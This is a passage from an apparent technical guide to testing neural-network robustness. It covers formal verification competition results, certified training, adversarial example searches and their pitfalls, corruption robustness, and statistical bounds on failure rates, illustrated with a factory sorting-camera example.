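A network's design also affects whether a verifier reaches an answer in time. The best evidence comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which the organisers run many proof tools on the same networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July.

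### The verification competition

All networks use one standard file format and all properties use another, and the organisers run the tools on rented computers. Each team chooses one of three computers that cost the same but differ in processors and graphics cards. An *instance* is one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

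In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. At least half the participants had voted for each regular benchmark. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 92%, and CEA-List's PyRAT came third with 79%. Neither gave a wrong answer. Numalis' Saimple did not take part in 2025 or 2026, so a buyer can't compare it with these tools.

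The 2025 edition used the same scoring and had 16 regular benchmarks, 9 extended benchmarks and seven ranked tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 points.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the regular benchmarks from 2026. The last column counts wrong answers from all the tools except Agate. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 wrong answers, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

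| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved | Wrong answers, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 140 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 4 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
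| Malware classifier (MalBeWare) | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 14 | 45 | 0 | 9, one by α,β-CROWN |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

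Some answers may be wrong even where the last column shows zero. For most instances nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so a proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties and got full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which a counterexample could be found, so a false proof was unlikely to be exposed. There is reason to doubt ACT's proofs, because on a benchmark of distorted digits, where eight of the 72 properties are false, it found one counterexample and received penalties for the other seven.

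SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network's outputs, searches around the extremes, and reports a property as true if the range it has found contains no violation. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer calls its results "high-confidence but unsound". It still got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026, because its answers there agreed with those of the real verifiers. A customer who needs a proof should therefore check a tool's soundness as well as its score.

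SoundnessBench tests whether verification tools claim to prove false properties. The α,β-CROWN team designed it around counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. In 2025 every property in it was false, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug. The 2026 version also appears to include true properties, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the regular track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight.

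The number of wrong answers also depends on how strictly the organisers check counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice because rounding made some counterexamples work on one computer but not on another. With exact checks, the tools gave 62 wrong answers in the regular track. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, more claimed proofs conflicted with a counterexample, and the total rose to 495. In 2026, only a counterexample that passed the exact check could invalidate a proof.

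The tools' scores are probably higher than a tester would achieve with them on a customer's network. Teams choose their own tool's settings, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple to see how well simple methods perform. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting into cases. It solved 46% of the instances, most of them by finding counterexamples.

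### Why parameter counts mislead

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants) and five inputs. Reluplex needed days for the hardest properties, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The networks had not changed, so much of their apparent difficulty came from the tools and computers of the time.

VGG16 is an image classifier more than 10,000 times as large, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances and three other tools solved at least 15. The properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, nearly all the inputs are fixed, and many later units barely change. A claim to have "verified a network with 138 million parameters" could therefore cover only changes to one pixel of one photograph. The customer should ask how many inputs could change,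 and by how much.

The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, was among the hardest to verify. It contains a drone's controller, a simplified model of how the drone moves, and a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that must fall at each step if the controller is to bring the drone back to a steady state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties, although they solved all 80 instances in under 30 seconds each. PyRAT found eight counterexamples but no proofs. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the property covers whole regions of possible states, while most image properties cover only a small neighbourhood of one photograph. The tool also has to compare the function's values before and after a step, and these may be close, which leaves little room for approximation error.

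By contrast, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 malware instances, on networks with up to 1.5 million parameters.

The drone benchmark had to include a model of the drone because VNN-COMP checks only what a network computes from a given input, not how a machine behaves as it acts on the outputs over time. Sasaki describes a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for such feedback loops.

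### What makes an architecture hard to analyse

A small number of inputs helps because the tool can split the input domain into smaller boxes and compute tighter bounds on each. Halving the range of each of two voltages gives four boxes. Halving 20 inputs gives about a million, and halving 3,072 gives far too many to check. This helps explain why five tools solved every instance for the two-level lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters (many of them zero) but only two inputs. On images, tools usually split on the ReLU units instead.

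The difficulty of a proof depends on how many units are *undecided*, meaning that they could be on or off within the domain. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

A similar change works on the two-input network from the previous section. At radius 0.5, a designer can replace *h*₁, which is always on, with

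ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1.5,

which has the same value throughout the domain. Both new units are undecided, however, and the lower bound from linear relaxation falls from 0.25 to 0. The tool can no longer prove that the output is above 0, even though no output has changed. Branch and bound still succeeds, but it may have to consider eight combinations instead of two.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. One is *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1:

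share of *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

In a transformer's attention layer, the softmax function converts scores into weights, each of which depends on every score. The network then multiplies these weights by values that also vary with the input. A verification tool has to approximate both the softmax and the multiplication, and each approximation adds error.

*Layer normalisation* causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a group of values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation, recalculating both for every input. If a value lies within 1 of the mean and the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows results as large as 10, but the true result for a group of four values cannot exceed about 1.73. *Batch normalisation* uses a mean and standard deviation that stay fixed after training, so it only multiplies by constants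 and adds constants, which a verifier can handle exactly.

For this reason, α,β-CROWN's team simplified the vision transformers before offering them as a benchmark. The team limited them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The two networks label about 60% and 62% of unaltered photographs correctly. The team also filtered out the easiest instances, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the benchmark's 200 instances unsolved. A company can learn very little from these results about a full-size transformer.

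Step functions also make stability harder to prove. The traffic sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 and use activations that jump between those two values, which saves memory and power on small devices. One of them recognises 96% of German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 stability properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so most of the proofs failed because the networks were unstable. The remaining nine properties may also be false, or they may be true but beyond what the tools can prove.

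Some tools cannot analyze certain networks at all. Bright supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers (convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights across an image). Designers sometimes change a network to suit the tools. In one benchmark on database software, the original system used a switch to choose between several networks. Tools handled the switch badly or not at all, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the whole system. In another benchmark, the designers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. If a tester does this to a customer's product, the proof applies to the replacement, and the tester should state this in the report.

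### Lipschitz bounds

A *Lipschitz constant*, *L*, limits how fast a network's output can change anywhere. Changing an input by at most *r* changes the output by at most *L* × *r*. An input whose output is *m* above the threshold therefore stays above it under any change smaller than *m*/*L*. Once the tester knows *L*, they can compute a guarantee for each new part with only one run of the network and one division.

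The simplest way to get such a constant is to multiply the *norms* of the layers. When the largest change in any single input measures the size of a change, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights into one unit. In the two-input network, both hidden units have weights of size 1 and 1, so the first layer's norm is 2. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so its norm is also 2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, and the product is

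*L* ≤ 2 × 2 = 4.

The good part at (1, 0.5) has an output of 1.5, so this bound certifies a radius of 1.5/4 = 0.375. The true constant is 2. When both hidden units are on, for instance, the output is 2*x*₂ + 0.5, which changes twice as fast as *x*₂, and no other combination of units gives a faster change. The true constant certifies a radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75, the exact radius that branch and bound found.

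The product is too large because it assumes that every layer's worst case can happen at once. *h*₁ rises fastest when both voltages rise, but *h*₂ falls fastest when *x*₁ falls and *x*₂ rises. This error can multiply with depth. If ten layers each have a norm of 2, the product is 1,024, however small the true constant is. Finding the true constant means examining the combinations of on and off units, which runs into the same difficulty as exact verification.

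A designer can instead constrain the network from the start, for example by limiting every layer's norm to 1 during training. Shrinking the weights after training doesn't increase the certified radius. In the example, halving both layers and dividing the final constant by 4 to match lowers the bound from 4 to 1, but it also lowers the output for the good part from 1.5 to 0.375, so the certified radius is still 0.375. Training has to find weights that separate good parts from bad ones within the limit.

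Designers also look for layers whose norms multiply to a value close to the network's true constant. Measured by straight-line distance, each layer in the example has a norm of √2, and their product, 2, equals the true constant. The bound is tight because the two rows of weights in the first layer, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. It guarantees acceptance if the combined drift is less than 0.75, which covers independent drifts of up to about 0.53 in each voltage. The first calculation covered only 0.375 for the same network, and this one takes almost no extra work.

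### Training a network to be provable

*Certified training* uses the verifier's calculation during training. It reduces both the error on each example and an upper bound on the error within a small region around that example. This bound is usually calculated by interval bound propagation. The resulting network is easier to verify but may be less accurate.

The two-input network shows why. At radius 0.5, interval propagation gave a lower bound of −0.5, which was too low to prove the property. If training changed the weight on *h*₂ from −1 to −0.5, the bound would rise to 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.25, and interval propagation, the fastest method, could prove the property. However, the network would also respond less to the difference between the voltages. The original machine rejects a part with voltages (1, −0.3), but the retrained one would output 0.55 and accept it, which would be a mistake if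 the part is faulty.

Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method that combines interval bounds with training on deliberately altered images. The radius is the largest permitted change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. "Proved" is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the domain, and "undecided" is the share on which it ran for 1,000 seconds without reaching an answer.

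| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

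Raising the radius from 2 to 8 lowered the standard network's accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. The total loss from certified training may be larger, because the figures do not include the accuracy of the same networks after ordinary training. A radius of 8 is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a factory would give up a lot of accuracy for a guarantee that still does not cover the sorting camera's dimmed lamp.

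Verification can also be slow for networks with certified training. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

### Comparing candidate architectures

A company that has not yet chosen a network can ask a tester to compare several. Under ISO/IEC's three conditions (same task, same domain, same objective), every candidate for the sorting camera would have to label parts as good or faulty, be tested on the same parts over the same range of brightness, and be held to the same criterion, such as an unchanged label throughout that range.

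Many published figures don't meet these conditions. The CIFAR-10 results at radii 2 and 8 concern different domains, so they can't show which network is more stable. The traffic sign networks take images 64, 48 and 30 pixels across, and changing every pixel by 5 is a different disturbance at each size. The competition's success rates also can't be used to compare networks, because the designers often removed images that were too easy or had known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they did this separately for each network.

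The standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2 meet all three conditions, and α,β-CROWN tested both on 10,000 images with the same time limit. The standard network has more proofs (66.0% against 60.3%) but also more known failures (27.4% against 25.4%). The remaining images are undecided, so the share on which the network is both correct and stable lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may be more robust but harder to verify.

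If a customer or regulator requires proofs, the standard network is better. If the buyer mainly wants fewer mistakes, the comparison doesn't settle which network is better, and the wide network's slightly higher accuracy may matter more. The tester could spend more time on the wide network's 1,433 undecided images, but another 1,000 seconds for each could take about 400 hours. A single "robustness score" for each network wouldn't show these undecided cases.

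## Searching for inputs that make the network fail

A tester can also search for failures directly, without trying to prove that none exist. A successful search yields a counterexample, but one that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network give a wrong output.

### Following the gradient

With white-box access, the tester can calculate the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. The standard search, *projected gradient descent*, uses it in a loop:

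1. Start from the original input, or from a random point in the permitted range.
2. Calculate the gradient at that point.
3. Move the inputs by one step in the direction that brings the output closer to a failure.
4. If the new point lies outside the permitted range, return to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat until the decision changes or the steps run out.
6. Restart from another random point.

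In the two-input network, both hidden units are on for the good part at (1, 0.5), so the output is 2*x*₂ + 0.5. The gradient is (0, 2), so only *x*₂ affects the output near this point. One step of 0.8 against the gradient reaches the known counterexample at (1, −0.3), where the machine rejects the part. If each voltage may drift by only 0.5, the fourth step of the loop moves the point back to (1, 0), where the output is 0.5. Every later pass through the loop ends at the same point. Branch and bound showed that 0.5 is the true minimum, but the tester could not know that from the search alone.

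A search can also miss a failure. Suppose another good part has voltages (0, 1) and each may drift by up to 1.3, so that (1, −0.3) is within range. At (0, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), and the search lowers both voltages together until both hidden units are off. The output there is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so the search stops, whatever the step size. Restarting from a random point may help. With small steps, about 19% of the starting points in the range lead to a failure, so five random restarts would miss it 35% of the time and ten would miss it 12% of the time.

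Step size matters more in larger networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a search that adapts its step size instead of keeping it fixed. It starts with steps twice as long as the permitted radius. When fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have brought progress, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. With the most common measure of progress, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks.

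### Searching without the weights

A tester with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the output changes. Each step takes one extra query per input value, so the voltages need two and a small colour photograph needs 3,072. Random search usually needs fewer queries. The program changes a random part of the image, keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls, and discards it otherwise.

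If the system returns only labels, the tester has no score to follow but can still sample inputs. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, sample only the outer surface of the permitted region, because larger changes are more likely to cause errors. They keep every input within its possible values and discard points that lie within the radius of two known inputs with different labels, since the right answer there is unclear. For example, if a known faulty part had voltages (1, −0.5), the point (1, −0.3) would be much closer to it than to the good part, and the network would probably be correct to label that point faulty. The rule reduces false alarms, but it can also discard real errors near the boundary between good and faulty parts.

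A tester can also train a similar network as a substitute, use its gradients to search for adversarial examples, and try them on the customer's system. This can work because adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one used to create them, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Examples made in a single step transferred somewhat better than those made in several.

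Some tests can need too many queries to run on real equipment. The black-box part of Croce and Hein's test suite uses up to 5,000 queries per image. Testing 1,000 images therefore takes up to 5 million queries, or nearly six days on a device that processes ten images a second.

### Defences that only defeated the test

Many published defences against adversarial examples seemed to work until someone ran a stronger search. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Often the defence had stopped the search from finding failures without making the network any less fragile.

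To reproduce this in the example, suppose the designer converts the output *y* into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−100*y*)), and the machine accepts parts above 0.5. Every decision stays the same. But for the good part at (1, 0.5), the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. A gradient search that starts there never moves, and a careless tester would report that the part is safe at any radius.

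Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published image classifier. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, and the search became effective once they divided the network's scores by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels. Kurakin and colleagues describe another misleading result, in which networks trained on adversarial examples did better on altered images than on unaltered ones. The program that altered the images had used their true labels, which left patterns that the networks learned to exploit.

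To make such mistakes less likely, Croce and Hein combined four searches into *AutoAttack*, which has no settings to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different measures of progress, one is another gradient method, and the last is a random search that still works when the gradient is zero. They ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers and measured each network's *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the search finds no permitted change that alters the label. In all but two cases, the result was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10%.

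*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) bases a public ranking on AutoAttack. In November 2020, the highest-ranked network for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Four published defences scored between 0% and 1.35%, although they labelled 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly. A network with no defence scored 0%.

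Designers can adapt to a fixed suite, deliberately or not, which weakens it as a test. Croce and colleagues therefore invite *adaptive attacks*, searches that an expert designs for one particular defence. These take time and skill. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could build such attacks, and the best agent broke 21% of the real defences in their collection. Given its date, this figure is a poor guide to current agents.

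### What defended networks achieve

*Adversarial training* is the defence that has held up best. For each training example, software searches for a change that increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered example correctly. With a ten-step search, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. In the table, ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, relative to an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture where Bunzel could find one.

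| Data set and radius | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images | Average loss across defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The newest network on the list dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The losses are approximate because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources that may have used different training recipes.

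The highest scores have required a great deal of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% on CIFAR-10 for a network trained on 500 million samples, seven in eight of them synthetic. The current leader, introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), has the same architecture. Its score also depends on the search method, and is about three points higher under a plain 50-step gradient search (78.21%) than under AutoAttack.

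A robust accuracy of 75.28% is an upper limit, since a better search might find more failures. Proofs give a lower limit. At the same radius, α,β-CROWN proved 35.5% of images robust for the standard network in the previous section, but the two figures come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower limits on the same robust accuracy.

For many factories, adversarial training would not be worth the lost accuracy. A loss of 8.5 points means 85 more mistakes in every 1,000 photographs. If nobody can tamper with the images between the camera and the network, the factory would be accepting those mistakes to guard against a threat it hardly faces. A face recognition gate or a malware filter is different, because people have a reason to deceive it.

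*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at radius 8 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection software catches nearly all of them. This is a fair point about systems that have such a detector, though an attacker could then search for changes that fool both the detector and the network. The radius is still small by factory standards, since a dimmed lamp changes the pixels far more.

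### Why one score is not enough

The permitted change affects the result as much as the search does. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended networks, using 1,000 images for each network and type of change. They limited the change to each image by several measures, including the largest change to any one value, the straight-line distance from the original, and the total of all the changes. The table gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks after searches of up to 12,000 queries per image, each query being one forward or backward pass through the network.

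| What the training was meant to resist | Largest change 8/255 | Straight-line distance 0.5 | Total change 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Straight-line distance | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| Total change | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

A different network performs best in each column. The network in the top row keeps two-thirds of its labels when all 3,072 values can change by 8/255, for a total change of about 96. It keeps only 7.8% when the total change is limited to 12 but the search can concentrate that change on a few pixels. The network in the bottom row looks very weak here, but it ranked first of 20 when the limit was on the number of changed pixels.

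Rankings also change with the size of the perturbation. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. A customer comparing two networks should therefore ask for robust accuracy plotted against this distance, and look at the part of the curve that matches the expected disturbance.

The third influence is the budget, the number of queries a search may make. For one ImageNet network and a straight-line limit of 3, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3%. Scionis and colleagues' combination of searches lowered it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. With a limit on the largest change, however, AutoAttack gave the lower figure for 17 of the 30 networks. Because more queries can lower the measured accuracy, comparisons between search methods need equal budgets, and *AttackBench*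 (2024) gives each gradient method 2,000 queries.

More searching can only lower the estimate, which is useful when a company is choosing between networks. If a short search already puts a new network below the thoroughly tested old one at every radius, the tester can reject it without searching further. But a new network that looks better after a short search may look worse after a longer one. Scionis and colleagues also used only gradient methods, so a network with the zero-gradient problem could still get a good score.

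If a tester finds no failure, they can conclude only that the searches they ran, with the budget they had, found none among the changes they considered to the chosen inputs. This does not establish that the network is robust, but it is still useful if the searches were strong and the changes were the right ones.

### Natural perturbations

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish robustness to deliberate changes (adversarial robustness) from robustness to unintended ones such as blur, rain or a change in brightness (*corruption robustness*). To measure corruption robustness, the tester usually applies each perturbation to every test image at several levels of severity and reports the accuracy at each level, rather than searching for the worst case.

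Public benchmarks usually have five levels. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rotation, where level 0 is no rotation and level 1 is up to 10 degrees. Such levels are of little use to a factory unless someone matches them to its equipment. For the sorting camera's lamp, the levels could be 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% below normal brightness. Levels for sensor wear need to be based on measurements. A tester could photograph the same test card with new and old cameras, compare their noise, contrast and dead pixels, and set the highest level to match the worst camera still in service.

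An average over the levels can hide a failure. If the sorter is 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 41% accurate at the five levels, its average accuracy is 86%, but the customer needs to know that it stops working somewhere between 30% and 50% dimming. The tester should test more levels in that range to find out where.

Perturbations also occur together. Arif and colleagues point out that a lane detector may cope with fog alone and with motion blur alone but fail when both are present. If three perturbations acted independently and individually left accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, their combination would leave 50.4%. The tester can't assume independence, but the number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly, and three perturbations with six levels each, counting zero, already require 216.

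TestifAI runs tests with one or two perturbations and trains a statistical model to predict the results for three or four. On five image and language tasks, it estimated the average accuracy to within 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. An error of that size could change whether a network passes a 90% criterion, and predictions for single combinations may be less accurate than the estimate of the average. Testers would do better to use such a tool to find suspicious combinations and then test the network on those directly.

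A network that withstands chosen changes may still fail under natural ones, and vice versa. In the two-input network, a chosen change of 0.8 to one voltage can flip the decision, but the failing amplifier never flips it, even though it moves *x*₁ by up to 1.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Croce and colleagues rank networks separately for common corruptions, and Bunzel warns that results for corrupted images may differ from AutoAttack's. Neither Bunzel nor Scionis and colleagues tested the networks they compared on natural perturbations, so their figures don't show how closely the two kinds of robustness are related. But if resistance to one kind of deliberate change is such a poor predictor of resistance to another, a tester has no good reason to infer resistance to blur or dim light from either, and a claim that covers both deliberate and natural changes needs a test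 for each.

### What a report should disclose

A customer can use a search result only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the search. The report should state how many inputs the tester used, how the tester chose them, and how many the network labelled correctly before any change. It should describe the type and size of the changes, how the tester measured their size, and any limits that keep the inputs physically possible. It should also name each search method and its version, and give the number of steps and restarts, the maximum number of queries per input, and the tester's level of access to the network.

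The tester should also show that the search was working. One check is to raise the permitted change until failures must exist, then see whether the search finds them. In the two-input network with the probability output, a gradient search from (1, 0.5) would find nothing even at a radius of 10, where failures do exist, which would show that the search was broken. Another check is to run at least one method that does not use gradients.

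For the sorting camera, a usable statement might read: "Network version 3.2 labelled 960 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs correctly. For 310 of these 960, AutoAttack, with full access to the weights, found a way to alter the label by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. It found no such change for the other 650." The robust accuracy on this sample is then at most 65%.

The tester should include the failing inputs with the report. Someone who knows the product can then check whether the correct label stayed the same. In Afzal and colleagues' counterexamples, it sometimes changed. The customer can also test the network on these inputs again after retraining, but the tester needs to repeat the search as well, because the retrained network may fail on different inputs.

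## Estimating failure rates from samples

To estimate how often the customer will encounter failures, a tester draws inputs at random from those the system receives in use, runs the network on each, and counts the errors. A search for failures can prove that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in use.

### Accuracy and its margin of error

Suppose the sorting camera labels 960 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs correctly. Its measured accuracy is 96%, but another 1,000 photographs would give a slightly different figure. A *confidence interval* shows how large the difference could be. For a measured accuracy *a* on *n* photographs, an approximate 95% interval is

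*a* ± 1.96 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

This gives an interval of 94.8% to 97.2%. With 96 correct out of 100, the interval would be 92.2% to 99.8%. If many testers repeated the procedure with new photographs, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many photographs.

The interval describes the whole mixture of photographs and can hide a bad condition, just as the average can. The same 960 correct answers might break down like this:

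| Lamp | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 600 | 590 | 98.3% | 97.3% to 99.4% |
| 10% dimmer | 300 | 288 | 96.0% | 93.8% to 98.2% |
| 20% dimmer | 100 | 82 | 82.0% | 74.5% to 89.5% |

If the claim is 90% accuracy with a lamp up to 20% dimmer than usual, the last row refutes it. The customer may also want to know the accuracy to expect in production. If the lamp is normal 90% of the time, 10% dimmer 8% of the time and 20% dimmer 2% of the time, weighting the rows by these frequencies gives 97.8%. Testers usually do better to choose the number of photographs for each condition separately and weight the results afterwards, because a random sample would contain only about 20 photographs taken with the lamp at its dimmest.

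ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical methods, would require testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold and to justify how they divided it. Dividing the domain into more parts increases the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 20 parts and 95% confidence for each, one of the 20 limits will be wrong on average. Using 99.75% confidence for each part keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more, but each part then needs more tests.

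### When no test fails

The formula for the interval breaks down if every answer is correct, because it gives an interval of zero width. The tester can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be without making such a result surprising. If the network fails on a share *p* of inputs, one random test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

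(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. About 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000, and about 3 million support 1 in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the 1 in 1,000 claim would then take about 4,700 tests. The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the limit too low.

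Labels usually cost more than computing time. At ten photographs a second, the sorter could process 3 million in three and a half days, but a person who needed five seconds to label each one would take more than 4,000 hours. Claims about missed defects are even harder to test, because only faulty parts count toward the sample. If 1% of parts are faulty, the factory must photograph about 300,000 parts to collect 3,000 faulty ones.

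The 3/*n* rule also depends on three assumptions. First, the draws must be independent. Ten nearly identical photographs of each of 300 parts give little more information than 300 photographs, so the limit is about 1 in 100, although the test report may list 3,000 tests. Second, the labels must be correct. If the person labeling the photographs overlooks hairline scratches and the network learned from that person's labels, both will make the same mistakes, which will count as successes in the test. Third, the test conditions must match those in use and occur in the same proportions. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recognition system intended for equal numbers of men and women. Its measured performance can change when 80% of the speakers are men, even if it handles each group as well as before.

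If the customer retrains the network to correct a failure in the sample, the tester needs a new sample to estimate the new failure rate, because passing the old one shows only that the repair worked on those inputs.

### Sampling compared with search

Random sampling can take many draws to find a failure in the two-input network, whereas the gradient search from the previous section found one in a single step. For the good part with voltages (1, 0.5) and a drift of up to 0.8, the failures lie in a strip where *x*₂ is between −0.3 and −0.25, which covers about 3.1% of the square of permitted voltages. Twenty random draws miss the strip with probability 0.969^20, or about 53%, and it takes 96 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

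Failures are even rarer just beyond the stable radius of 0.75. At radius 0.76, they cover less than 0.7% of the square, and a tester needs about 460 draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

Sampling can also find failures that a search misses. For the part at (0, 1) with a drift of up to 1.3, a gradient search that starts from the part itself never finds a failure. Random draws don't depend on the slope, and about 380 of them have a 95% chance of finding one.

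The 3.1% figure is a failure rate in practice only if every drift in the square is equally likely. If small drifts are more common than large ones, the machine will reject this part less often. Wang and colleagues classify such estimates as "statistical verification", a term that a buyer could easily take to mean proof.

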